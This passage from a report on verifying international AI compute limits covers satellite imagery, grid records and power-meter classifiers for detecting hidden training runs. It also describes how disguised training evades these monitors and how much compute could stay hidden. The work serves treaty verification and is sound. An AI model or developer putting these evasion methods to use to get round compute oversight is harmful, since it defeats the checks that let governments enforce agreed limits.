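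The Ajman images also show how much analysts depend on being told where to look. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing to indicate a data centre. Khazna did not announce the data centre until October, and a company building in secret would not announce it at all.

### How Epoch AI turns fans into megawatts

Epoch AI starts its search for data centres with leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings there and matched them to a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. Looking into one site also turns up others, as when a search for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio led to Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

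The researchers then buy images sharp enough to count fans, ideally with pixels of 30 cm or less. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, they built a model that estimates how much heat a unit can remove from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. This gives the IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

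The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts:

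144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

Most estimates of data centre power from satellite and aerial images are approximate. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an implausible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW).

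Permits and company documents help to catch mistakes in estimates made from images. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives their number and size. Six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW for the power of each building at the Stargate site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

To estimate a site's chips from its power, Epoch AI usually assumes that the site holds the chip models its owner was buying at the time. This works less well for a front company, whose purchases may be unknown or recorded under another name. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. Epoch AI has since largely answered the objection about power, at least for large sites, but estimates of the number and type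 of chips still depend on knowing the owner.

### Signs that a site is running

Cooling equipment shows how much computing a building could support, but not whether anyone is using it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses signs of activity to date the start of operations at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. One sign is coloured smears from spinning fan blades, which appear because satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments. Others are water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. The report estimates that the site had 81,000 H100e in August 2026, about eight times as many as the example cluster.

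Images can suggest which buildings hold AI chips, because these chips need heavy cooling. At Horinger, two of the three zones have such cooling and the third does not. Scher and Thiergart doubted that satellites could distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

The gaps between images are a bigger problem. Epoch AI had seven high-resolution images of Horinger by August 2026, and its published timeline for the first building has no entries between June 2025 and March 2026. A 90-day training run could start and finish within such a gap. A government could buy images far more often, but it would first need to know which building to watch.

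Thermal cameras measure heat directly. The example cluster would release about 10 MW of heat from a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. That is 5 kW per square metre, about five times the intensity of midday sunlight, although most of the heat would leave through the cooling equipment as warm air or vapour. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day, because the chips run constantly. Cold stores and round-the-clock factories may look similar.

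Drones already provide useful thermal images. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW building on the Vineland data-centre campus that was reportedly due to start up in October 2025. Its rooftop cooling was fully installed by March 2026, but SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, judged from thermal images that the building was not operating. The HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels. The Federation of American Scientists thinks these would probably show useful detail at data centres, but leaves testing this to future research.

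### How much the searches have found

Epoch AI's database now covers 96 data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used data that located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million H100 equivalents, or about 3 million. Their figure probably dates from soon after the database launched in November 2025, when it covered just over a dozen sites.

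The increase shows how much researchers can learn by working through more sites, not that they have become better at finding hidden ones. Epoch AI starts with the biggest sites, and the 96 it covers average about 157 MW each, more than ten times as much as the example cluster. It acknowledges that some data centres are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power.

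Coverage is also better in the United States than elsewhere. Epoch AI's older, separate database of GPU clusters relies less on images. Epoch AI's *Coverage* estimates that in early 2025 this database included only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. Neither database shows how often secret sites are detected, because most owners of the sites they cover were not trying to hide them.

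### Clymer's classifier

The closest thing to a measured detection rate comes from a classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer released in 2025, which sorts images into data centres and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer labelled the smallest a small university cluster.

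Koopmanschap and Barten do not explain how the classifier works or how many sites Clymer tested. Without the number of sites, the perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret. If the sample contained ten such sites, a method that catches only 74% of sites that size would still find all ten about one time in 20, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. With 30 sites, a perfect score would rule out detection rates below about 90% with the same confidence. The four misses are even weaker evidence about small sites, since a method that catches half of them would miss four in a row about one time in 16.

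The test also does not show that the detection limit is 10 MW. The largest site the classifier missed was 3.2 MW, so the limit could be anywhere between that and the size of the smallest site it caught. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 H100e figure is based on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

In a search of a whole country, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not report it. They cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. If a classifier examined a million ordinary buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would produce 10,000 false alarms, far more than the estimated number of real sites. Analysts would then need sales records, permits or electricity records to narrow the list.

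Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite detection reliable above 10 MW, but the Federation of American Scientists is much more pessimistic. Its report considers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and still warns that finding them from scratch may not be feasible, because the buildings can look too generic. It describes automated detection as mostly conceptual. The two assessments differ partly because recognising a data centre in a chosen image is much easier than finding one in an unfamiliar province, which is what detecting a secret programme would require.

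### Why smaller clusters disappear

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the cooling equipment at sites of three sizes with that of ordinary American commercial buildings to show how the signature fades as a site shrinks.

| Cluster | Power | Visible cooling equipment | How common it is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Cooling-tower array or large chiller plant | Cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², but only 3% of smaller ones |
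| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
| 100 H100e | About 0.1 MW | A few outdoor condensers beside a 12-metre container | Packaged air conditioning on 43% of buildings |

The example cluster fits in about 2,000 square metres, so an array of cooling towers beside it would look out of place. But 3% of small buildings have a cooling tower, so among a million small buildings, analysts would have to judge whether each of 30,000 had far more cooling than its size required.

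The amount of cooling a site needs also depends on how efficient its chips are. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1.1 million H100e and 946 MW of IT power, or 0.85 kilowatts per H100e. The Huawei chips at Horinger need about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would therefore need about 8.5 MW with chips like those at Colossus 2 and 21 MW with the Huawei chips. A hidden site that used the Huawei chips would be easier to spot, and hidden sites become harder to find as chips become more efficient.

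At 1,000 H100e, images are little help, although a cluster of that size could still break the strictest proposed ban in about a month.

### Disguised buildings

These sizes assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if someone is, even a cluster of 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out with full confidence, though hiding one would be difficult.

Reusing a factory could remove the mismatch between a small building and its large cooling plant. Many large industrial buildings already have a substation and cooling towers, so a 10 MW cluster inside one might change little on the outside. But reuse does not hide a very large project. xAI put its first Colossus data centre in a former appliance factory in Memphis, and the equipment it added outside was plainly visible. The Federation of American Scientists says that xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines,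 but photographs from an aircraft showed 35 by April 2025. It calls this a clear violation and gives no response from xAI. The company later removed the extra turbines after complaints. Aerial photographs could also be used to check an agreement that limited visible equipment, although a state can close its airspace to aircraft and drones.

Building a data centre underground hides the hall but not the digging, the power supply or the need to remove heat. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how large a site would have to be for these sensors to detect it, and they expect concealment to weaken the signals.

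An underwater site would be harder to run. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge underwater sites a less likely route than underground or industrially disguised sites on land. They find that satellites would probably not detect the heat of a working site unless the water was shallow and calm. Installation would be more conspicuous because it needs large pressure vessels and specialised ships. Only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and their tracking signals are public.

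Maintenance is an even bigger obstacle, on land as well as under water. Teague and colleagues report that Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3. At the same rate per chip, the example cluster would have nearly five a day. Not all of them would need a technician, but a hidden site on land would still need regular staff and spare parts, and somebody might notice the traffic.

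A secret hall inside a declared data centre avoids most of these problems, because the site is already expected to have cooling, power lines and staff. Epoch AI's method could not reliably detect such a hall. At a site that declared 200 MW, a hidden 10 MW hall would add 5%, far less than the usual error in the method's estimates.

### Inspecting suspect buildings

Baker and colleagues propose a different check for hidden halls, the IAEA's design information verification, in which inspectors compare a facility with the plans its operator has declared. At a data centre, they would look for rooms missing from the plans that could hold undeclared chips. Images taken during construction could help, because exposed foundations can sometimes show how many rows of racks a hall will have, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

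For undeclared buildings, Baker and colleagues suggest combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI development, proposes letting the United States and China each demand inspections, either at random or at sites they suspect. The proposal is aimed at a training run spread over tens of thousands of small locations, which images would be unlikely to find. It also relies on the technicians who would have to visit each location, some of whom might report it.

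Inspecting every known data centre above 10 MW is manageable. Ten teams that each visited two sites a week would inspect about 1,000 in a year, close to the upper end of Pilz and Heim's estimate of how many such data centres exist. Pilz and Heim estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are above 0.1 MW, and the same teams would need 10 to 30 years to inspect them all. Neither estimate includes disguised buildings.

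Delay would hinder inspectors less at a data centre than it did at Kalaye, where Iran altered the premises before inspectors could take samples. An operator can wipe the data from a training run in minutes, but 10,000 H100s fill about 1,250 heavy servers. Moving them would take many lorries, and satellites could watch the building from the moment inspectors asked to visit. Inspectors who found the servers would have proof of an undeclared site, but not of what the servers had computed.

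### A visible building with an unknown user

Someone who hides a training run in rented compute does not need to disguise a building. DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, is the fifth-largest site by power in Epoch AI's database, at 473 MW. DayOne builds data centres for other companies to use, so the buildings do not show whose models run there. A tenth of the site's power would supply nearly five clusters of, for example, 10 MW each. Nothing suggests that any of its customers is hiding a training run, but satellite images would look the same if one were.

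Epoch AI says it sometimes does not know who uses a data centre or how much of it they use, even when its analysis of the site is otherwise complete. AI developers and the cloud companies that host them often keep their agreements secret for ordinary commercial reasons. A satellite image would have helped an investigator find the Jakarta data centre where INF Tech used rented racks, but it would not have shown that INF Tech was using them. Only Indosat or its tenant could have provided the contract.

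## Electricity: grid records and experiments with power meters

The racks in Jakarta and the halls in Johor Bahru draw power that is metered and billed. These measurements could help an investigator find an undeclared site, because a large cluster uses a lot of power day and night. At a known site, second-by-second changes in power could show whether the chips are training a model. Utilities already keep records that help find undeclared sites. Detecting training needs faster meters, and most of the evidence for it comes from experiments published in 2026.

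### Searching utility records for an undeclared site

Over its 90-day run, the example cluster would use:

10 MW × 24 hours × 90 days = 21,600 MWh

Most commercial buildings use far more electricity at some times of day than at others. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how analysts could search utility records for customers whose use is high and nearly constant. A cluster that trains continuously fits that pattern well, probably better than one running a chatbot, whose load tends to follow its users' waking hours.

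Many innocent customers fit this profile too. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants run around the clock, and so do cryptocurrency mines, which are buildings full of computers that earn digital coins by calculating. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. Pilz and Heim estimate with 70% confidence that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. They think this estimate is probably too low, because it misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves.

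An investigator could quickly rule out most of these customers. A smelter ships metal, and a cold store receives food by lorry. A cryptocurrency mine ships nothing and looks much like an AI data centre from the outside, but it should have earned coins with the electricity it used, so an inspector could ask to see its earnings.

Smaller sites are much harder to find in utility records. At 1 MW, a cluster's records resemble those of hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and telephone exchanges, and the first three also resemble a small cluster in satellite images. At 0.1 MW, the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that Pilz and Heim estimate are hard to pick out, because the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of similar size. Utility records and satellite images stop being much use at about the same size, but they test different things, so one might reveal a 10 MW cluster in a disguised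 factory that the other misses.

Investigators also need access to the records. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could obtain another country's grid data by espionage or place devices that measure activity on the grid. They cite economists who compared China's electricity use with its reported growth and suspected officials of exaggerating it. But national totals are far too coarse to reveal a cluster. China uses roughly 10,000 TWh a year, so a 10 MW site running all year would add about 0.001%.

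A developer can stay out of utility records by generating its own power, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider fairly easy at any scale. They add that American policies encouraging data centres to bring their own generation may make off-grid sites normal, so a private power plant may not look suspicious. Wasil and colleagues mention that a data centre could also be placed inside an existing power station. In both cases the fuel supply still leaves a record. A gas generator that was 40% efficient would burn roughly 5 million cubic metres of gas to supply the example run, all of which someone would have to sell and deliver.

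Grid faults may reveal some hidden data centres. Data centres protect their computers with batteries and backup generators, and they often switch to them when the voltage dips. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, a review of 160 documents by the independent researcher Dileep Cheerla (2026), describes a single line fault on 22 July 2026 that caused about 3,800 MW of load to move to backup supply in the area of PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. A site that has started its generators usually stays off the grid for at least 20 to 30 minutes. Cheerla collected these events to test engineers' models of data centres, but they could also help detect concealed ones. A supposed warehouse that dropped its whole load after a brief dip and reconnected half an hour later would be worth inspecting. Cryptocurrency mines would cause false alarms, since they were involved in 28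 of the 32 large events that the Texas grid operator has analysed since January 2023. Data centres also react inconsistently: one site in Virginia shed a fifth of its load in one dip and all of it in a milder one.

### Why training has a rhythm

A load that looks flat on an hourly record can rise and fall every second. During training, chips draw close to full power while they calculate and much less while they wait for one another's results. The whole cluster waits at the same moment, so its total power draw drops sharply. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, explains that ordinary cloud computing has no such pattern because millions of unrelated jobs start and stop at different times.

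*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives figures for the H100, which draws about 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle. With power supplies that are 90% efficient, the largest swing the grid would see is:

(700 − 100) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 667 watts per chip

For 10,000 chips, the swing is 6.7 MW, more than half of the example site's load. Real swings may be smaller, because waiting chips do not always drop to idle power. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models a drop of about 30%, while *EasyRider* says that large clusters can shed 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second.

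Estimates of how often power use swings also differ. Ko and Zhu cite grid monitoring that links AI data centres to swings of about one cycle a second (1 Hz), with the calculating phase lasting 55 to 80% of each cycle. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* reports measured swings ranging from one a second to one every few tens of seconds.

Dominion, an electricity company in Virginia, has detected such a rhythm from outside the data centres. Fast instruments on its grid recorded a swing of about 0.40 Hz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds, over a year. Engineers first took it for a grid stability problem, but Cheerla reports that the cause was the data centres' workload. The record does not show whether that workload was training, but it does show that the rhythm of a computing job can pass through a site's transformers and power supplies and still be measurable on the grid.

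### Recognising training on a single chip

Three studies from 2026 tested whether power readings can distinguish training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that the chips report. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measures power with a probe on a chip's power cable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a single meter for a whole data centre. The studies define success differently, so the percentages in the table are not directly comparable.

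| Study | What it measured | Readings per second | Main result | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings reported by the chip, on nine GPU models | 1 | 98.2% of classifications correct | 43–87% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cable of one H200 | 10 million | 97% of classifications correct | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
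| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole data centre | 20 | At least 96% of training caught, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute recordings caught, but 87% of runs within a day |

Nvidia's chips report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and similar figures, which software can read every second without slowing the chip. Rahman and Tajdari collected these readings during 1,404 runs of 162 tasks, including language-model training, chatbots, scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. They then built a classifier to separate training from everything else. Energy use helps distinguish training from running a model because, for the same amount of text, training takes about three times the calculation and therefore about three times the energy.

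The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the innocent readings, which it judged in 30-second windows. If an ordinary data centre had the same mix of work, that rate would give:

2,880 windows a day × 3.06% ≈ 88 false alarms per chip per day

Errors like these probably cluster around a few kinds of program, so some honest customers would set off the alarm constantly and others never. A monitor would have to combine many windows before acting.

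Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. After retraining on a disguise, the classifier caught it every time. The 43 to 87% in the table is for new disguises whose designers knew how the classifier worked. Disguised training was much easier to recognise when it ran on several chips at once, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. This matters because large runs use many chips, although the biggest machines in the study had only eight.

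But the operator's own software delivers these readings, so a dishonest operator could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say that a regulator would need tamper-proof readings, a secure channel for sending them and protected monitoring software.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that problem by clamping their probe around the cable, where the operator's software cannot change what it measures. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks, and tested the classifier on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's weights and is limited by the speed of its memory. Keeping only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, barely reduced the classifier's accuracy.

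The experiments also included 680 recordings of training under four disguises. The classifier detected three of the four at least 99% of the time, even when its training data did not include that disguise. For the fourth, a rule that checks for the brief dip in power during updates raised detection to at least 98%. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%, which would lengthen the example run from 90 days to between 125 and 293 days.

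Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, later took the opposite approach. He recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 and fitted a model only to idling and declared inference, with no examples of training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, but a large training run would set off thousands of monitors at once, so a verifier could ignore isolated alarms.

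This approach depends on the first recording. If the recording leaves out a kind of permitted work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly and the verifier notices. If the operator manages to include some training in it, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Testing the monitor on known training exposes some of these failures but not all, so inspectors would have to control what the chips did during the recording.

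### One meter for a whole site

A site with 10,000 chips would need thousands of probes, each placed next to the hardware. Kimpson and colleagues investigated whether one meter on the supply cable would be enough. They simulated a data centre in which one large training run takes 90% of the computing power and several small jobs share the rest. For comparison, they simulated the same site with inference in place of the large run. Power draw also fluctuates during inference, but without the regular pattern of training, because requests start and finish all the time.

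A real training run does not keep perfect time either. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so overheating or a congested network can slow the whole cluster for anything from seconds to hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. The researchers therefore used a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow a faint tone that drifts in pitch:

1. Cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds each.
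2. In each slice, measure how strongly the power swings at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Compare each of these strengths with the middle value for its slice. A steady beat stands out, while a general rise in power does not.
4. Choose one frequency per slice so that together they form the strongest path through the recording, and deduct a penalty each time the path moves to a different frequency.
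5. Average the result over the slices and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but a standard shortcut finds the best one without trying them all. The penalty separates training from noise. A drifting beat moves gradually, so a path that follows it loses little to the penalty. Random peaks are scattered, and a path that jumps between them loses most of what it gains. In one example, a site without a large training run scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91, which the researchers set so that 1% of simulated recordings without the large run would exceed it.

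Using this tracker, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training, even when the rhythm drifted widely. The best fixed-frequency test detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those whose rhythm drifted moderately.

They then tried eight types of disguise at 46 settings, and the tracker caught at least 95% of the training at 43 of them. Only one type seriously weakened the tracker, and the best version of that type hid 73% of five-minute recordings.

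Since a large run lasts for weeks or months, a verifier can combine many recordings. The test kept a running total of the evidence and raised the alarm only when chance could hardly explain it. Counting alarms would not be enough, because at a 1% error rate an honest site would set off about three a day. The running total wrongly flagged 3 of 2,000 simulated honest days. It caught 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would add little, because the evidence did not build up over time for 25 of the 200 runs. About one in eight would therefore probably escape for the whole 90 days.

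Disguising a training run takes much more compute, though. Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model with and without the disguise and compared the compute needed to reach the same quality. The most effective version of the disguise needed 93% more. Another version needed 267% more, and the tracker still caught every run within six hours. With 93% more compute, the example run would take about 174 days on the same chips. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 19,300 chips and almost twice the power, which would make the site easier to find by other means.

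The extra compute needed for the disguise is the least certain of their results. It was measured on a model with 30 million parameters, while the model used earlier to estimate network traffic had 400 billion, and nobody has published the same measurement for a large model. Tuning the training to suit the disguise cut the extra compute from 93% to 81%.

### From simulation to real sites

The simulation of training follows Ko and Zhu, who took their figures from published measurements but could not test the result against a whole data centre, because companies keep such records private. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference simulation themselves and have not compared it with real power data, so the 1% false-alarm rate may not hold at a real site. Data-centre models have a poor record of predicting how sites react to grid faults, which is another reason for caution about untested models.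 Cheerla found only two comparisons of a standard model with measured grid events, and the model did not match the measurements in either.

Other loads with a regular cycle also set off the alarm. Kimpson and colleagues tested five that trained no model, including inference requests arriving in regular bursts, a non-AI program with a similar cycle and a chip's own power-control system. Several detection rules, some more elaborate than the tracker, flagged each load in at least 97% of recordings. On a real A100, the power-control system produced a rhythm between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz, which includes Dominion's 0.40 Hz. In a large cluster, the rhythms from different chips' control systems should largely cancel out because they are not synchronised, but the regular cycle of a busy inference service would not. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the operator what the machines are doing, and inspectors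 can check the answer in case it is dishonest.

The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the rate of much ordinary grid monitoring, the tracker detected only 33% of training. Transmission grids already use faster instruments. Cheerla notes that they report 30 or 60 times a second, and a utility could install one where a site joins the grid, without entering the site. A meter there would measure a hidden run together with everything else on the site. The smallest run simulated used a fifth of the computing power behind the meter. A hidden 10 MW hall at a 200 MW site would be only a twentieth of the total, so a verifier would probably need a meter for each hall and permission to install it.

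Efforts to protect the grid may also weaken the signal. Southern Company, an American utility, limits swings between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 MW at each site, according to Cheerla. The example cluster's main rhythmic swing would be around 2.5 MW, which should be within the limit. A cluster ten times the size would exceed it, so its operator would have to smooth the load, for instance with batteries, leaving no rhythm to track. Kimpson and colleagues note that a battery charges and discharges in time with the training, so a second meter on the battery would still record the rhythm. The limit also gives utilities their own reason to measure the frequencies the tracker searches.

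The tracker also misses training that has no rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. A run whose steps last longer than about 3.3 seconds falls below that range, and *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* uses steps of one to ten seconds. The tracker could search lower frequencies, but it would need longer slices. Training in which chips no longer work in step is a harder problem, and Kimpson and colleagues leave such methods out of their study. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Generating the attempts is inference, so a large part of the work may look like an ordinary chatbot service.

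### Measuring how much a site has computed

Wasil and colleagues hoped that inspectors could estimate a site's total FLOP from its energy use. A companion study, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), suggests that this gives only a loose limit, because the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of computation. The measured energy per operation on an A100 ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the number format the chip used.

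They then calculated how much undeclared work could hide behind declared work without raising total energy use above what an honest operator might use. In the worst case, the hidden work could reach 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for declared work, even if the verifier knew the declared work's number format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. In a test, they hid 0.41 times that capacity. The hidden operations were simpler than real training, which uses more energy per operation and would be harder to hide.

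Further checks brought the worst case down to 0.059. These include re-running the declared work on trusted machines and knowing how fast the operator's chips ran, but no method for checking that speed is ready for use. The figures also come from single chips of one model, and nobody has worked out the limit for a whole site. For now, an energy total can show that a site is large enough to break a rule on total training compute, but not that it has done so.

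### Power readings and rented compute

Power readings are most promising where a provider rents out chips, because the provider wants to know what its customers are doing and controls the equipment. Customers usually cannot alter the provider's readings. Seferis and Fist's method for catching split training runs assumes that each provider can recognise training on its own chips, and Rahman and Tajdari present their classifier as a way to do this. The classifier needs no access to the customer's code or data. A customer that leases whole servers could falsify the power readings reported by the chips, but the provider can still put a meter on the rack.

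Knowing what a tenant is doing does not show who the tenant is, so providers would still need know-your-customer checks. A classifier also would not settle every legal question, because the American rule exempts recommender systems, which also have to be trained.

Power readings might also link accounts that pretend to be unrelated. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, looked for data centres whose power rises and falls together, using the one-second readings that utilities already collect. Their index measures how much of the variation at several sites follows one common pattern. For N sites of similar size with an average correlation of ρ between them, it is:

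index = (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N

One method compares power use at several sites, looking for swings that last 10 to 30 seconds, which one-second readings can capture. With three sites, unrelated loads score 0.33 and perfectly matched ones score 1. The method needs no examples of training and also shows which sites' loads are moving together. In tests on a simulated grid with three AI data centres, it separated matched loads from unrelated ones by a wide margin.

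A provider could try the same comparison on the racks of different customers. If the power draw of fourteen supposedly separate tenants rose and fell together, they would probably be sharing a training run. Nobody seems to have tested this on rented racks, and the power draw of honest customers might also synchronise. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) examines whether a shared power limit can cause this. A training run that exchanged results 500 times less often, as in the experiments Seferis and Fist cite, would produce far fewer shared swings in power to match.

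None of this helps if the provider is part of the scheme. A regulator would then need its own meters on racks it chose itself. Those meters would not identify the customer, but the regulator could compare their readings with the provider's bills.

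## Estimates of how much compute could stay hidden

Every detection method described so far misses something, so treaty negotiators would want to know how much compute a determined state could hide from all of them at once. Published estimates range from a single building with 10,000 H100e to a programme with about 3 million. They differ mainly in their assumptions about inspectors' skill and the size of the world's chip stock. Nobody can check these forecasts, because nobody has publicly identified a hidden training programme.

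### The largest site that could escape notice

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three jobs: preventing prohibited use of chips that inspectors already watch, making sure that new chips go only to watched sites, and finding chips that were hidden when the agreement began. As the limit falls, the first two jobs take more resources because more organisations could break it, but they remain possible. Inspectors can track individual chips and, in the worst case, switch off a data centre or halt a factory. The search for hidden chips fails first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more ordinary buildings to check.

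Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to find most sites down to about 10,000 H100e if the owners don't try to hide them. If the owners do, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They base the 10,000 figure on Clymer's small test of satellite images but give no calculation for the 100,000 figure, and they say the effects of deliberate concealment are very uncertain.

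Intelligence agencies may be better than public researchers at finding hidden compute, but two of their usual tools look weak for this purpose. Intercepted internet traffic shows little because the chips in a cluster exchange results over the site's internal network. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect the vibration of compressors and fans only from close by, so they could help confirm a suspicion about a particular address or underground site, but not search a province.

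The amount of compute that could stay hidden also grows as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt increases about 1.6 times each year. At that rate, it would be about ten times higher after five years, so a 10 MW building, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect today, would then hold 100,000 H100e of the newest chips. Tracking new chips from the factory would stop this growth, since a hidden site would have only the older chips it held when the agreement began.

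### The Plan A estimate

The most detailed forecast of a hidden programme comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. They take joint control of the chip supply, locate existing chips and move them to data centres that both can audit.

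A supplement to the scenario estimates that China could hold back 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

Several other figures from the same work are consistent with this range once converted to the same unit. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The table applies the percentages to that total, which is an approximation because the supplement measures them at the start of the deal.

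| Figure | What it describes | Share of 200 million | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1.4% | Compute diverted without unambiguous evidence, 80% range | 0.1–1.4% | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| 98.5% traced | Chips that the two governments could locate | 1.5% untraced | 3 million |
| 1.5 million | Median estimate for the hidden programme, before allowing for later detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| 500,000 | Assumption in one branch of the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |

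The 98.5% comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text. It looks like a rounded version of the worst case, in which China keeps everything investigators fail to trace. The median of 1.5 million is near the middle of the range, and its resemblance to the 1.5% is a coincidence. The 500,000 is an input to the scenario, towards the lower end of the range. The project thinks investigators would very likely detect a programme of that size, but the scenario's arithmetic conservatively assumes they can catch it only while it is diverting the chips, not once it is running.

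Plan A's percentages look optimistic compared with the public evidence. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the Plan A range. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough bound of a million unaccounted-for chips is about 5%. Neither figure is directly comparable with Plan A's, because the smuggled chips went to many buyers and many of the unaccounted-for chips have ordinary owners. Still, Plan A needs far better enforcement than there has been so far.

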